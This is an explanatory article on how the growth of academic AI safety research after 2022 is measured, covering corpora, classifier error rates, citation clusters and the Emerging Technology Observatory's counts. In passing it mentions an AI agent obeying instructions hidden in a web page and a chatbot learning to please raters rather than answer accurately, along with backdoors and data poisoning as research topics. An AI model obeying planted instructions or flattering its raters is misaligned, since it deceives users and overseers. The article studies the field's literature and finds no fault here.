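# Bibliometric evidence on the growth of academic AI safety research after 2022

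## What is counted and how a count is made

AI safety research tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether through design faults, misuse, or a system's pursuit of goals its makers never intended. Universities, AI companies, government institutes and non-profits all publish work in the field. Bibliometrics measures research by counting papers and examining who writes them, which words they use and which earlier papers they cite. Several groups have applied it to AI safety, and nearly all report fast growth after 2022.

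Counts of AI safety research differ widely. In *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, estimated that about 45,000 AI safety articles appeared between 2018 and 2023. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) found 2,182 in six years of papers from ten large conferences. Both figures can be right because the two groups searched different sources and used different criteria.

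The year 2022 is the dividing line because OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Until then, large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict and write more of it, had mostly interested researchers and software developers. Within months they were a consumer product. The dividing line is only a convenience, since the field was already growing. *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020), the first quantitative study of the field, reported a clear rise in activity from 2015. It noted that AI safety had survey papers but no quantitative analysis, and set out to provide one that would identify trends, gaps in knowledge and areas for future research.

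### A field without a border

Someone counting cardiology papers can start from the cardiology journals, but AI safety has had no comparable starting point. When ETO staff set out to measure the field, they found no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading repositories and no widely accepted standard for what belongs. The most important repository here is arXiv, where AI researchers post papers before or instead of formal publication. None of its 40 computer science categories is for safety. Robustness, explanation and fairness appear in the description of the machine learning category, computer ethics comes under "Computers and Society", and security shares a category with cryptography. A safety paper can be in any of these categories, among a much larger number of papers on other subjects.

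The field now has a journal, the Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected papers in 2026, with plans to accept submissions from everyone in October. Its editors want theoretical or otherwise principled work, reject benchmark papers without review, and are unlikely for now to consider papers on ethics or governance, so even all its issues together would cover only a small part of the field.

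The lack of a dedicated venue affects how researchers count safety papers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) wanted to compare safety papers with papers on AI ethics. For ethics, they could use the complete proceedings of two conferences, 1,770 papers in all. They knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so they started with an earlier collection of 383 papers and added 1,397 from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers, for a total of 1,780. The safety total depends on how many websites they searched, so the similar totals don't show that the two fields are the same size.

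### The research that may or may not count

Alignment is the least disputed part of what counts as AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes it as research on building AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human control. A typical paper might train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers and then test whether it has learned to please the raters rather than answer accurately.

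Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a trained model to learn how it represents things and reaches its answers. Explainability is the older and broader aim of giving a person a reason for a particular output, often with a method applied afterwards, such as marking the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a diagnosis. People use the two words loosely. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, counted 11 explainability papers in 2026 against 2 the year before. It traced the revival to methods that probe the inside of models, so the same heading now covered a different kind of work.

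Robustness is a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual, noisy or chosen by an attacker. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand attackers, such as someone who alters a few pixels so that a car misreads a stop sign, or who hides instructions in a web page so that an AI agent obeys them. A robust system can still reliably do the wrong thing, and *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, treats robustness as often necessary for safety but not sufficient.

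Fairness research examines whether a system treats groups of people unequally, as a lending model does if it refuses more applicants of one race without good reason. Privacy research tries to stop personal information in training data from leaking out, or to train models without pooling that information. Silva and Oduro examined ten conferences and counted 2,754 papers on fairness and privacy combined, more than all the papers they classed as safety.

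Anyone counting AI safety papers has to decide whether to include these related topics, and two definitions cover most of the options. Silva and Oduro chose a narrow one because AI companies use it in the policies that determine which risks they act on. ETO wrote a broad one to capture most of what people plausibly mean by "AI safety". The earlier paper *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) also argues for a broad definition, on the ground that AI safety extends older engineering practice in making systems safe.

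| | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe | Research on making AI systems work as intended with few harmful side effects |
| Robustness | In for language models and agents, out for narrow image models | In |
| Explanations of outputs | Out | In |
| Unwanted bias | Out, unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models | In |
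| Privacy-preserving training | Out | Mostly out |
| Example | Silva and Oduro | ETO |

Most papers outside the narrow definition fall into one of two other categories. AI ethics covers harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions. Reliability covers robustness, uncertainty and explanation for narrow or deployed models.

### From a pile of papers to a list

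A count begins with a corpus, the set of papers to search or sort. ETO's *Documentation* describes a corpus of over 280 million scholarly articles from five platforms, of which ETO uses only those with an English title or abstract. Silva and Oduro used 69,290 accepted papers from their ten conferences. A wide corpus includes safety papers from medical or law journals, but its records are messy. Conference proceedings have cleaner records, but they leave out preprints, workshop papers and company reports, where a good deal of safety work appears. A corpus can also change over time. After one round of corrections, some of ETO's publication counts went down, according to its *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*.

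A count needs a definition of AI safety research and a way to apply it to thousands of papers. *Identifying AI Research*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, describes four ways to identify AI papers in general, and people who count safety papers use much the same methods. A keyword search is easy to run and repeat, but it can pick up words used in other senses. Silva and Oduro point out that "alignment" may refer to lining up two images, and "bias" may be a statistical quantity. A database's own subject labels save work where they exist. A citation cluster is a group of papers that cite one another heavily, whatever words they use. A classifier is a program that decides from a title and abstract whether a paper belongs, usually after learning from examples labelled by people. Researchers have recently used language models with written instructions for the same task.

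Human readers are still the standard for judging other methods, but they are slow. One person reading an abstract a minute would need about 29 working weeks to get through Silva and Oduro's corpus.

### Checking the errors

Suppose a corpus holds 1,000 papers. A careful reader goes through all of them and finds 50 on AI safety. A program sorts the same papers and flags 60. (These figures are invented.)

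| | Reader: safety | Reader: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: safety | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Program: not safety | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged papers that are safety papers, which is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of safety papers that the program finds, which is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Making the program less strict raises recall but lowers precision, because it misses fewer safety papers and flags more irrelevant ones. Precision is much easier to measure, because someone only has to read the 60 flagged papers, whereas estimating recall means searching the 940 rejected papers for the 10 that the program missed.

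The program's total is too high by a fifth, but its estimate of growth can be much further off. If only 5 papers in 1,000 were about safety in an earlier year, the same program, with the same error rates, would find 4 of them and wrongly flag about 21 others, for a total of 25. The real number would have risen tenfold, from 5 to 50, while the program's count rose only 2.4 times, from 25 to 60. A steady rate of false positives therefore hides growth from a small start. The program can also show growth that never happened if more unrelated papers begin to mention "safety" in their abstracts and are wrongly flagged.

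Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two labellers, corrected for chance. In the table the program and the reader agree on 970 papers of 1,000, or 97%. That is less impressive than it looks, because nearly everything is a "no". A lazy program that rejected every paper would still agree with the reader 95% of the time. The correction works from how often each labeller says yes. The program does so for 6% of papers and the reader for 5%, so by luck alone both would say yes on 0.3% of papers (0.06 × 0.05) and no on 89.3% (0.94 × 0.95). Chance agreement is therefore 89.6%, and

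kappa = (0.970 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) ≈ 0.71.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the lazy program would score, and 1 means perfect agreement. By a common rule of thumb, values between 0.61 and 0.80 are "substantial". Kappa can be much lower than raw agreement. When Silva and Oduro had two language models judge whether safety or ethics was a main aim of each paper, the models agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Two labellers who make the same mistake still agree, so a high kappa is better evidence that the labels are consistent than that they are correct.

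### Number, share and growth

The simplest measure is the number of papers per year, which rises when a field grows but also when conferences accept more papers of every kind. To correct for this, the number of safety papers can be divided by the number of all papers in the same corpus and year, which gives a share. Silva and Oduro report both measures. In their corpus, safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, a 38-fold increase, while the share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, about 13-fold. The increases differ because the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020.

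When the corpus covers all of science, someone must decide which papers are about AI as well as which are about AI safety, so both the numerator and the denominator of the share are uncertain. To identify AI papers, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) trained a classifier on the subject tags that authors choose on arXiv. Its precision was 0.83 and its recall 0.85, which are good results but still leave many papers misclassified.

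Growth of 300% means there are four times as many papers, not three, because the increase is added to the original 100%. This is the same as a "fourfold increase", though 300% sounds larger. ETO reports that the number of articles grew 312% between 2018 and 2023, to a little over four times the 2018 figure, which is about 33% growth a year.

Growth multiples also depend heavily on the starting count. If one field grows from 5 papers to 100 and another from 1,000 to 2,000, the first has grown 20-fold by adding 95 papers, while the second has only doubled by adding 1,000. A large multiple therefore means little without the starting and ending counts. A small starting count also makes the multiple sensitive to missed papers. If the search missed 3 papers in the first field's earliest year, the true starting count was 8 and the multiple drops from 20 to 12.5. Missing 3 papers in the latest year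 would hardly change it. For a young field, the few papers in the earliest year therefore deserve more checking than the hundreds in the latest.

### Publication lag

Papers appear some time after the research is done. For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set a deadline of 1 August 2025 for full papers and sent final decisions on 8 November. The research dates from the first half of 2025 or earlier but is counted under 2026. On the same schedule, the first AAAI conference open to work begun after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was in 2024, so a response to the release should show up in conference counts a year or more later. Silva and Oduro find the sharpest rise between 2023 and 2024, which fits this timing, though other developments in AI in 2023 could also have contributed.

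Databases then need time to collect what has appeared. The 2026 data refresh in ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* stops at 2024. Silva and Oduro excluded the 2026 papers they had gathered because several of that year's proceedings had not yet appeared. Incomplete data can make a growing field appear to shrink. If a field grows by 50% but the database holds only 60% of the year's papers so far, the count falls by 10%. Shares are less affected because missing papers lower both the numerator and the denominator, provided the papers added late resemble those added early.

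## Clusters of papers that cite one another

Researchers who work on the same problem tend to cite the same earlier papers, so citations can reveal a research community before its members have agreed on a name for it. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) uses citations to sort much of the world's published research into tens of thousands of clusters in its Map of Science. Two studies have used the map to look for safety research. Their data end before the growth that followed ChatGPT, so they provide a baseline for it.

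### How CSET builds the map

Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021) described the original method in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth*. They combined four large databases of scholarly work, one of them Chinese, and treated two records as the same document if at least three of six details matched, such as title, year and authors' surnames. That left 237.6 million documents. More than half had no recorded citations or references, so the method could not sort them and they were dropped.

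The team began with the 55 million papers that both cited other papers and were cited themselves, with 1.4 billion links between them. They used the Leiden algorithm to search for the grouping with the highest modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share that would fall there by chance. For example, six papers might form two groups of three, with every paper linked to the other two in its group and a single link joining the groups. Six of the seven links, or 86%, fall inside the groups, compared with 50% expected by chance, so modularity is 0.86 − 0.50 = 0.36. Putting all six papers in one group gives a modularity of 0, because every link would fall inside that group even by chance.

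The algorithm has a setting that controls how finely it divides papers into clusters. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 values and chose the one that came closest to an average of several hundred papers per cluster, so cluster sizes partly reflect their choice. They then dissolved clusters of fewer than 50 papers and assigned each leftover paper to the cluster it shared the most links with. This produced 126,915 clusters containing 104.9 million papers. Most clusters are much narrower than a field in the usual sense. Review articles typically survey a single topic, yet on average only 24% of the papers a review cited were in its own cluster.

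CSET has since changed its clustering method. The old method could group papers on very different subjects just because one cited another. Since December 2025, the map has combined citations with the similarity of titles and abstracts, according to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*. It now has nearly 92,000 clusters, which do not match the old ones one-to-one.

### Choosing the safety clusters

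The algorithm doesn't label its clusters by topic, so an analyst has to decide which ones concern safety. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system learns its goal from people's behaviour or feedback instead of having a programmer specify it.

The researchers first drew up search terms for each area, such as "adversarial example" and "human feedback". They left out "distributional shift" because people use it in many parts of machine learning. They then listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained one of the terms and at least half were AI papers. After reading the titles of 20 to 30 prominent papers in each, they removed 29 clusters, including ones on spelling correction and electronic health records. For each of the remaining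 13, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts, estimated what share was relevant, and dropped the cluster if the share was below 40%, which left eight.

| Area | What the cluster mostly contains | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
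| Interpretability | Making neural networks and other models easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour, feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% |

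The eight clusters held 15,197 papers in total. About 12,700 of these were on the three areas, based on relevance estimates that could each be off by ten percentage points. An appendix to the same study gives lower estimates for the last two clusters, 56% and 59%, which would reduce the total to about 12,400.

Toner and Acharya compared the 15,197 papers with the 1.9 million in clusters where most papers were about AI, and concluded that safety may be less than 1% of AI research. The count of 15,197 includes irrelevant papers from the eight clusters and leaves out safety papers scattered through others. For example, a paper on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning might be in a cluster on general reinforcement learning. ETO later estimated the share at about 2%, using a classifier applied to each paper individually.

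The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014. They began to grow around 2015, after two papers had introduced adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail, and growth accelerated around 2017. Interpretability also grew fast in the second half of the 2010s. Reward learning started with more papers and grew less sharply, perhaps because interest in robotics had been steadier than interest in deep learning. The United States led in all three areas. Chinese output rose quickly in robustness but remained far behind in interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. Toner and Acharya suggest that the EU's 2016 data protection law may have helped, since some people read it as giving a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

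Some of this research is only loosely connected to safety. Much of the reward learning work seemed intended to make robots more responsive to individual users, and Toner and Acharya called it a more awkward fit than the other two areas. Most of the work that used the term "AI safety" fell outside these three areas. An appendix describes a ninth cluster of 1,268 papers and books, which includes both *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an influential 2016 list of technical research problems, and Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near*. Only about 41% of the cluster was relevant to safety. A keyword search for "AI safety" would have found part of this small cluster and missed most of the much larger literature on adversarial examples.

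Toner and Acharya also rejected a cluster of 548 papers on language processing because they judged only 16% of them relevant. That was reasonable at the time, but language models became a major subject of safety research after 2022. Counting only papers in the original eight clusters would probably miss much of the new work.

### Eighteen clusters on trustworthy AI

Toney and Probasco (2023), in *Who Cares About Trust?*, relied more on search terms, taking 13 from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): accountability, bias, explainability, fairness, interpretability, privacy, reliability, resilience, robustness, safety, security, transparency and trust. At least one of these terms appeared in the title or abstract of 322,209 AI papers from 2010 to 2021, or 14% of the total. Many of these papers, such as those on using AI to check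 whether cyclists wear helmets, had nothing to do with trustworthy AI.

Toney and Probasco therefore used the papers only to locate clusters. They kept the 18 clusters in which at least 25% of papers contained one of the terms, then read the titles of the most central papers in each. All of these papers were relevant, including some with none of the terms in the title. Six of the clusters were about adversarial attacks, and others covered fairness, image privacy and robot security.

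AI papers mentioning reliability appeared in 15,103 clusters and those mentioning safety in 9,120, but those mentioning fairness appeared in only 958. Researchers in many parts of AI say that their systems are reliable or safe, whereas fairness is more often a specialist topic.

Three clusters stood out because they grew quickly from around 2017 and their papers also became more likely to contain one of the terms.

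| Cluster | Papers with a NIST term, before the rise | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | 25% | 57% |
| Federated learning | 24% | 45% |
| Explainable AI | 42% | 63% |

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The most common term in the federated learning cluster was privacy, and most definitions of AI safety would leave it out. The NIST terms also miss topics that Toner and Acharya included. At least four of the 18 clusters match ones on Toner and Acharya's list, but Toney and Probasco describe none of the 18 as being about reward learning.

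The rising percentages show how keyword counts can exaggerate growth. In the adversarial attacks cluster, the number of papers containing a term grew about 2.3 times as much as the cluster (57 ÷ 25). The ratio was 1.9 for federated learning and 1.5 for explainable AI. Some of the change in wording may reflect a real change in what people studied, but a keyword search would have counted it all as new research, even though researchers in these communities were already citing one another.

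ETO's follow-up *Who cares about trust?* counted 29,858 papers from the previous five years in the 18 clusters. Most of these were growing faster than three-quarters of the clusters on the map.

### The map after 2022

Before ChatGPT, Rahkovsky and colleagues forecast that some of these areas would keep growing. They predicted that 161 of 600 large AI clusters would increase their share of world research by at least 8% a year between May 2020 and May 2023. Interpretable machine learning ranked first among the general AI clusters and fairness ranked fourth, while clusters on adversarial attacks and imitation learning ranked highly in their own categories. The forecasts were rough, however: when the team tested the method on AI clusters in earlier years, correct predictions made up only 19% of the clusters that it had either flagged as fast-growing or missed.

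ETO has since used the map for short surveys of fast-growing research. For *Red-hot topics in AI research*, published in 2024, an analyst searched for clusters that had at least 2,000 papers from the past five years and were growing faster than 90% of clusters on the map. Of nearly 86,000 clusters, 39 qualified, and 21 of those were about AI. The AI clusters included work on gender bias in large language models, manipulation of facial recognition systems, and models that leak their training data. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, from the same year, identified similar themes, such as fairness, explainability and data poisoning.

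By spring 2026 the redrawn map had a cluster called "Security and Safety of Language Models". According to ETO's *Hot research topics in AI and cybersecurity*, it had grown faster over three years than 99.97% of clusters, or all but a few dozen of the 92,000. It also had at least 1,000 papers from the past five years, so the ranking isn't based on only a handful of papers. This is the map's best evidence that safety research grew rapidly after 2022, but a rank doesn't show how many papers appeared each year. And because the surveys were designed to find fast-growing clusters, they can't show whether safety research as a whole grew faster than the rest of AI.

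The map is poorly suited to that question. ETO describes it as a snapshot and warns against using it to trace how a field has changed. Its "AI safety" filter also returns clusters in which as few as 10% of recent papers are about safety. Between full updates, CSET adds each new paper to the existing cluster it cites most and creates no new clusters.

Even a full update is slow to pick up new fields. According to the ETO documentation, CSET forms the clusters from papers at least 1,000 days old and adds newer papers afterwards. The cut-off for the 2025 update was around the end of 2022 or the beginning of 2023, so CSET sorted everything published since into clusters based almost entirely on research done before ChatGPT. The language model cluster must have had enough early papers to form. A topic that began in 2024 would be spread among older clusters, and its growth would look like theirs.

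### Clusters built from text

Text clustering groups papers by their titles and abstracts, so it doesn't need citations. A language model turns this text into a list of numbers for each paper, with similar lists for papers on similar subjects, and another program groups similar lists. Papers can join a cluster as soon as they appear, which makes new topics easier to spot. But the groups can also reflect differences in format or writing style.

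*A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to arXiv papers and posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish and discuss alignment work. After skimming the five clusters the program produced, the team described their subjects as the alignment of agents, the alignment of tools such as language models, conceptual foundations, governance, and human values. Most of the work on foundations was on the forum and had little connection to the more applied research.

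When Kirchner and colleagues first counted publications by year, forum posts rose rapidly, but arXiv papers appeared to fall after 2020 because the dataset was missing recent papers. They had started from a bibliography compiled in early 2020 and added papers from other lists, many of which had not been updated since. To find the missing papers, they trained a classifier to distinguish alignment papers from the other papers that alignment researchers cite, ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence category, and added every paper that scored above 75%. With these additions, the number of arXiv papers rose steeply after 2020.

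The corrected count includes some false positives that the classifier inevitably let through, whereas the team had selected the original papers very cautiously to avoid them. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than its size. The original mistake is easy to repeat, because in any count based on reading lists, the figures for the most recent years depend on when someone last updated the lists.

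For *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), Xue, Zhang and colleagues collected 104,482 papers published at 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025, rather than relying on reading lists. Their program found more than 300 topics, which a language model named. Safety and robustness topics grew fastest in both papers and citations.

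Xue and colleagues don't say how many safety papers they found, and their data has gaps. Five machine learning and theory conferences contribute 264 papers in 2020 and 4,703 in 2021, a jump that must be due largely to missing records. The figures for 2025 are also incomplete. The ranking of topics is probably more reliable than any growth rate calculated from these numbers, as long as the missing papers aren't concentrated in particular subjects. The ranking also depends on how the topics are divided. Xue and colleagues list preference alignment, which trains models to give the answers people prefer, among the language model topics. Papers on preference alignment passed 200 a year by 2025, and many people would count at least some of them as safety research.

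*LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) clustered 14,648 papers about the limitations of large language models in two ways, to check whether the choice of method affects the trend. One method put each paper in a single cluster, while the other could assign it several topics. The methods agreed on several of the largest topics and showed broadly similar trends. The choice of corpus made more difference. Among arXiv papers, attention shifted towards security risks and alignment between 2022 and early 2025, but the mix of topics stayed fairly stable among papers drawn mostly from language processing conferences.

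Text clustering can also leave many papers unsorted. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) divided papers from ICLR, a large machine learning conference, into 113 topics, but 33.5% didn't fit any topic. The study required at least 50 papers per topic, so a new line of safety research could go uncounted in its first years and then seem to appear all at once.

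## A classifier run over the whole research literature

A classifier judges each article separately, so it can find safety research in any journal or conference, even if no citation cluster has formed, and count it by year. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) publishes such a count in the Research Almanac, an online dashboard of research trends launched in May 2023. ETO's launch post, *Introducing Research Almanac*, described the safety classifier as new and developed for the dashboard. The Almanac's best-known finding, that only 2% of AI research is about safety, first appeared in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

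### What ETO counts as safety

ETO staff wrote their definition of AI safety research with subject experts at CSET and revised it after several rounds of trial labelling. It is based on the idea that a system that did well on its test data may meet different data, different demands or deliberate attacks once people rely on it. An article counts if its main subject is making AI systems do their job under those conditions with few harmful side effects.

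A short "impact assessment" at the end of an unrelated article doesn't make it a safety article. An article on a new training technique that improves accuracy in general doesn't count either, even though accuracy helps robustness. Side effects have to follow directly from what a system does, so an article on whether widespread AI might destabilise some governments is also excluded. Developers often don't state what they intend. When they don't, the labellers assume that they don't intend anything a reasonable outsider would condemn. The labellers therefore treat a credit-scoring program that discriminates by race as not working as intended, and they count research on preventing this as safety research.

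| Usually in | Usually out |
|---|---|
| Robustness to noise, attacks and unfamiliar data | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Explainability | Most privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Unwanted bias in systems or their data | Arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean |
| Alignment with human values, and specifying goals correctly | Most public policy research |
| Monitoring, control, and testing in real use | Research agendas, and studies of the field itself |
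| User training, developer practices and governance that affect how a system behaves | AI tools for crime prevention or detecting hackers |

According to ETO, an article on how to make a system follow utilitarian values would probably count as AI safety research, but one arguing that developers should prefer utilitarianism to other moral theories probably would not. Policy research is less likely to count because it mostly tries to change the incentives of companies and governments. Labellers reject articles whose argument or relevance is unclear. A strict reading of the rule against research agendas would also exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the best-known papers in the field.

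ETO warns that people concerned mainly with longer-term risks may have a different body of research in mind.

### How the classifier learned

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labelled each as safety research or not. They drew some of the articles from AI research in general and the rest from conferences, workshops and online collections where safety papers were likely to appear. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, and their labels matched the originals 75% of the time.

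A few thousand examples are not many for training a classifier, so ETO used weak supervision. Its staff wrote or selected 83 rules, each of which could label an article as about safety or not, or leave it unlabeled. Of these, 69 were based on words, text patterns or dates in an article's title, abstract, venue or year of publication. The other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. As an invented example, one rule might label an article as safety research if its abstract contains "adversarial examples", and another might label it as not safety research if the abstract contains "intrusion detection". ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on a set of development articles.

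At least one rule voted on 99% of the development articles, and the average article received about five votes. Software then combined the votes into provisional labels for the training articles, including many from a set of 15,000 that nobody had labelled by hand. ETO trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on these labels to make the final classification. This method lets one rule label thousands of articles, but the model also learns the rules' mistakes.

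The Almanac counts an article only if a separate classifier has already marked it as AI research, so a safety article can be missed at either step. An earlier version of the AI classifier had a recall of 0.85, and the safety classifier has a recall of about 0.80. If their misses are independent, the two together would find about 68% of safety articles (0.85 × 0.80). The classifiers also have little text to assess for many articles, because ETO has no abstract in any language for 51% of its corpus.

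### Correcting the total for errors

On labelled articles that ETO had set aside for testing, the safety classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. These figures allow a simple correction to the 45,000 safety articles that ETO counted for 2018–2023. Multiplying by precision removes the false positives, and dividing by recall adds back the articles that the classifier missed:

45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798 ≈ 41,000.

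The correction looks small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. But it assumes that the test articles resemble AI research as a whole, and ETO's own scores show that they don't.

Besides precision and recall, ETO reports a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, an overall score that also reflects how well the classifier recognises articles that aren't about safety. The three figures are consistent only if about 31% of the test articles were about safety. Out of every 1,000 test articles, the classifier would then have found 247 of the 309 about safety and wrongly flagged 91 of the other 691, or 13%.

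The false-positive rate must be far lower than 13% across the whole literature. If 45,000 articles are about 2% of AI research, there are roughly two million AI articles. Wrongly flagging 13% of them would produce some 260,000 false positives, nearly six times as many articles as the classifier flagged in total. The rate is presumably lower because most AI articles are easier to reject than the ones ETO chose for labelling. For example, a paper on detecting crop disease in photographs is harder to confuse with safety research than one from a workshop on trustworthy AI.

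The meaning of 45,000 flagged articles depends heavily on how much lower the rate is. The table below compares three possible rates, assuming two million AI articles and the published recall.

| Non-safety articles wrongly flagged | False positives | Correctly flagged | Precision | Estimated real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4,000 | 41,000 | 91% | 51,000 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 35,000 | 78% | 44,000 |
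| 1% | 20,000 | 25,000 | 56% | 31,000 |

The figure of 41,000 is therefore only an illustration. Recall may also differ outside the test set, since a safety article in a medical journal is probably harder to recognise than one from a safety workshop. The test set was also small. If ETO split its labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest of its data, the test set contained only about 420 of them, including about 130 on safety. With so few safety articles, chance alone could move recall by seven percentage points in either direction.

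The human labels are also uncertain. If about 31% of the double-labelled articles were on safety, two people labelling at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time, so the observed 75% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.42. The classifier's scores measure how well it reproduces labels on which trained readers often disagreed.

### Three editions

ETO has published three sets of figures, each covering six years.

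| Years | Safety articles | Growth, first year to last | Share of AI research | US authors | Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 312% | 2% | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 (calculated) | US 66%, China 365%, India 1,481% | About 3% (calculated) | 21% | 12% |

The figures for 2019–2024 are calculated from the Emerging Technology Observatory's country tables. American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles, or 21% of the total, so the total was between about 55,000 and 58,000, allowing for rounding. The same calculation from the Observatory's separate tables for all AI research gives between 1.8 and 1.9 million articles, which makes safety's share about 3%.

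The 315% growth reported in the first edition came almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. The second edition adds 2023, the first full year after the release, and ETO reports an especially big jump that year. Growth over the whole period was still almost the same as in the first edition, because it depends only on the first and last years, and the second edition also starts later.

Comparing the totals of different editions would exaggerate the growth. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) used the first edition to put the annual number of safety articles at around 1,800 in 2017 and over 7,000 in 2022. The second edition dropped 2017 and added 2023, and the total rose from 30,000 to 45,000. If nothing else had changed, 2023 would have needed about 17,000 articles to account for that rise, more than twice as many as 2022.

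Some of the increase probably came from adding articles published in earlier years. ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be materially incomplete, and it keeps adding older articles as its sources supply them. The figures for AI as a whole also suggest this. If safety remained at about 2%, the number of AI articles must have risen from 1.2 million in the first edition to around two million in the second, far more than one extra year could add. Comparing two years within the same edition is a more reliable way to measure growth, although missing articles in the most recent year can still make the result too low.

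### Why the share stayed near 2%

Safety research grew by a factor of about 4.15 between 2017 and 2022. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research as a whole grew by 121% over the same years, so safety's share of each year's AI articles rose by a factor of 4.15 ÷ 2.21, or about 1.9.

ETO's published share hides this increase because it pools all six years. If AI research grew at a steady rate, the 1.2 million articles would break down to about 130,000 in 2017, rising to 287,000 in 2022. Dividing DailyAI's safety figures by these totals gives a share of roughly 1.4% in 2017 and 2.6% in 2022. The first two editions also overlap in five of their six years, so even a large increase in the newest year would have changed the pooled share only a little, and rounding to a whole number hides small changes.

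The 2% figure therefore describes reasonably well how small the field was over six years, but it is poor evidence that the field's share did not grow. Semafor pointed out that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, is a major advocate of AI safety. Such a funder might welcome evidence that the field is neglected. But ETO chose a broad definition of safety, which increases the field's share and makes it look less neglected.

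### The falling American share

The share of safety articles with American authors fell from 40% to 30% and then to 21% across the three editions, but much of this fall comes from changes in the data. These shares correspond to about 12,000 American articles in the first edition, 13,500 in the second and 11,829 in the third. For the third edition, ETO dropped 2018 and added 2024. American output was 66% higher in 2024 than in 2019, so this change should have raised the American count, but the count fell by about 1,700.

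In the meantime, ETO had stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, which it said removed roughly 7% of its publications, spread fairly evenly across regions and fields. That would account for about 900 of the missing American articles. ETO also replaced its method for working out where authors are based, and the resulting corrections probably explain much of the remaining gap.

The earlier fall in the American share, from 40% to 30%, also looks too sudden to be real. The total rose by 15,000 articles between those editions, but the American count rose by only about 1,500. If the fall were real, American authors would have written 40% of the articles in the first edition but only 10% of those added. More likely, many of the added articles had no recorded country, which lowers every country's share because they still count towards the total.

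Missing country data may still be a large problem in the latest edition. The ten leading countries account for 31,796 safety articles, even with joint work between them counted more than once, so more than 40% of all safety articles have no recorded author from any of the ten. The figure for AI research as a whole is at least about 30%. Some of these articles come from other countries, but others have no country recorded. ETO says its new method still leaves some publications without a country and assigns others to the wrong one.

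Part of the decline is nevertheless real, because it also appears within a single edition. Between 2019 and 2024, safety output more than doubled in each of the other nine leading countries, while American output grew 66%. If each country grew at a steady rate, the American share of the ten countries' combined count fell from about 48% in 2019 to about 30% in 2024. Missing author affiliations could produce that drop by themselves only if their distribution across countries changed greatly over the period.

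American researchers' safety output grew about twice as fast as their AI output as a whole, which grew only 35%, so they didn't turn away from safety. Semafor reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers in 2017–2021 and 1% of Chinese ones. In the newer tables, the figures are 4.5% and 1.5%. Missing affiliations affect these percentages less because they reduce both the safety count and the AI count. The American percentage hardly changed, even as the American share of the world's safety articles appeared to halve.

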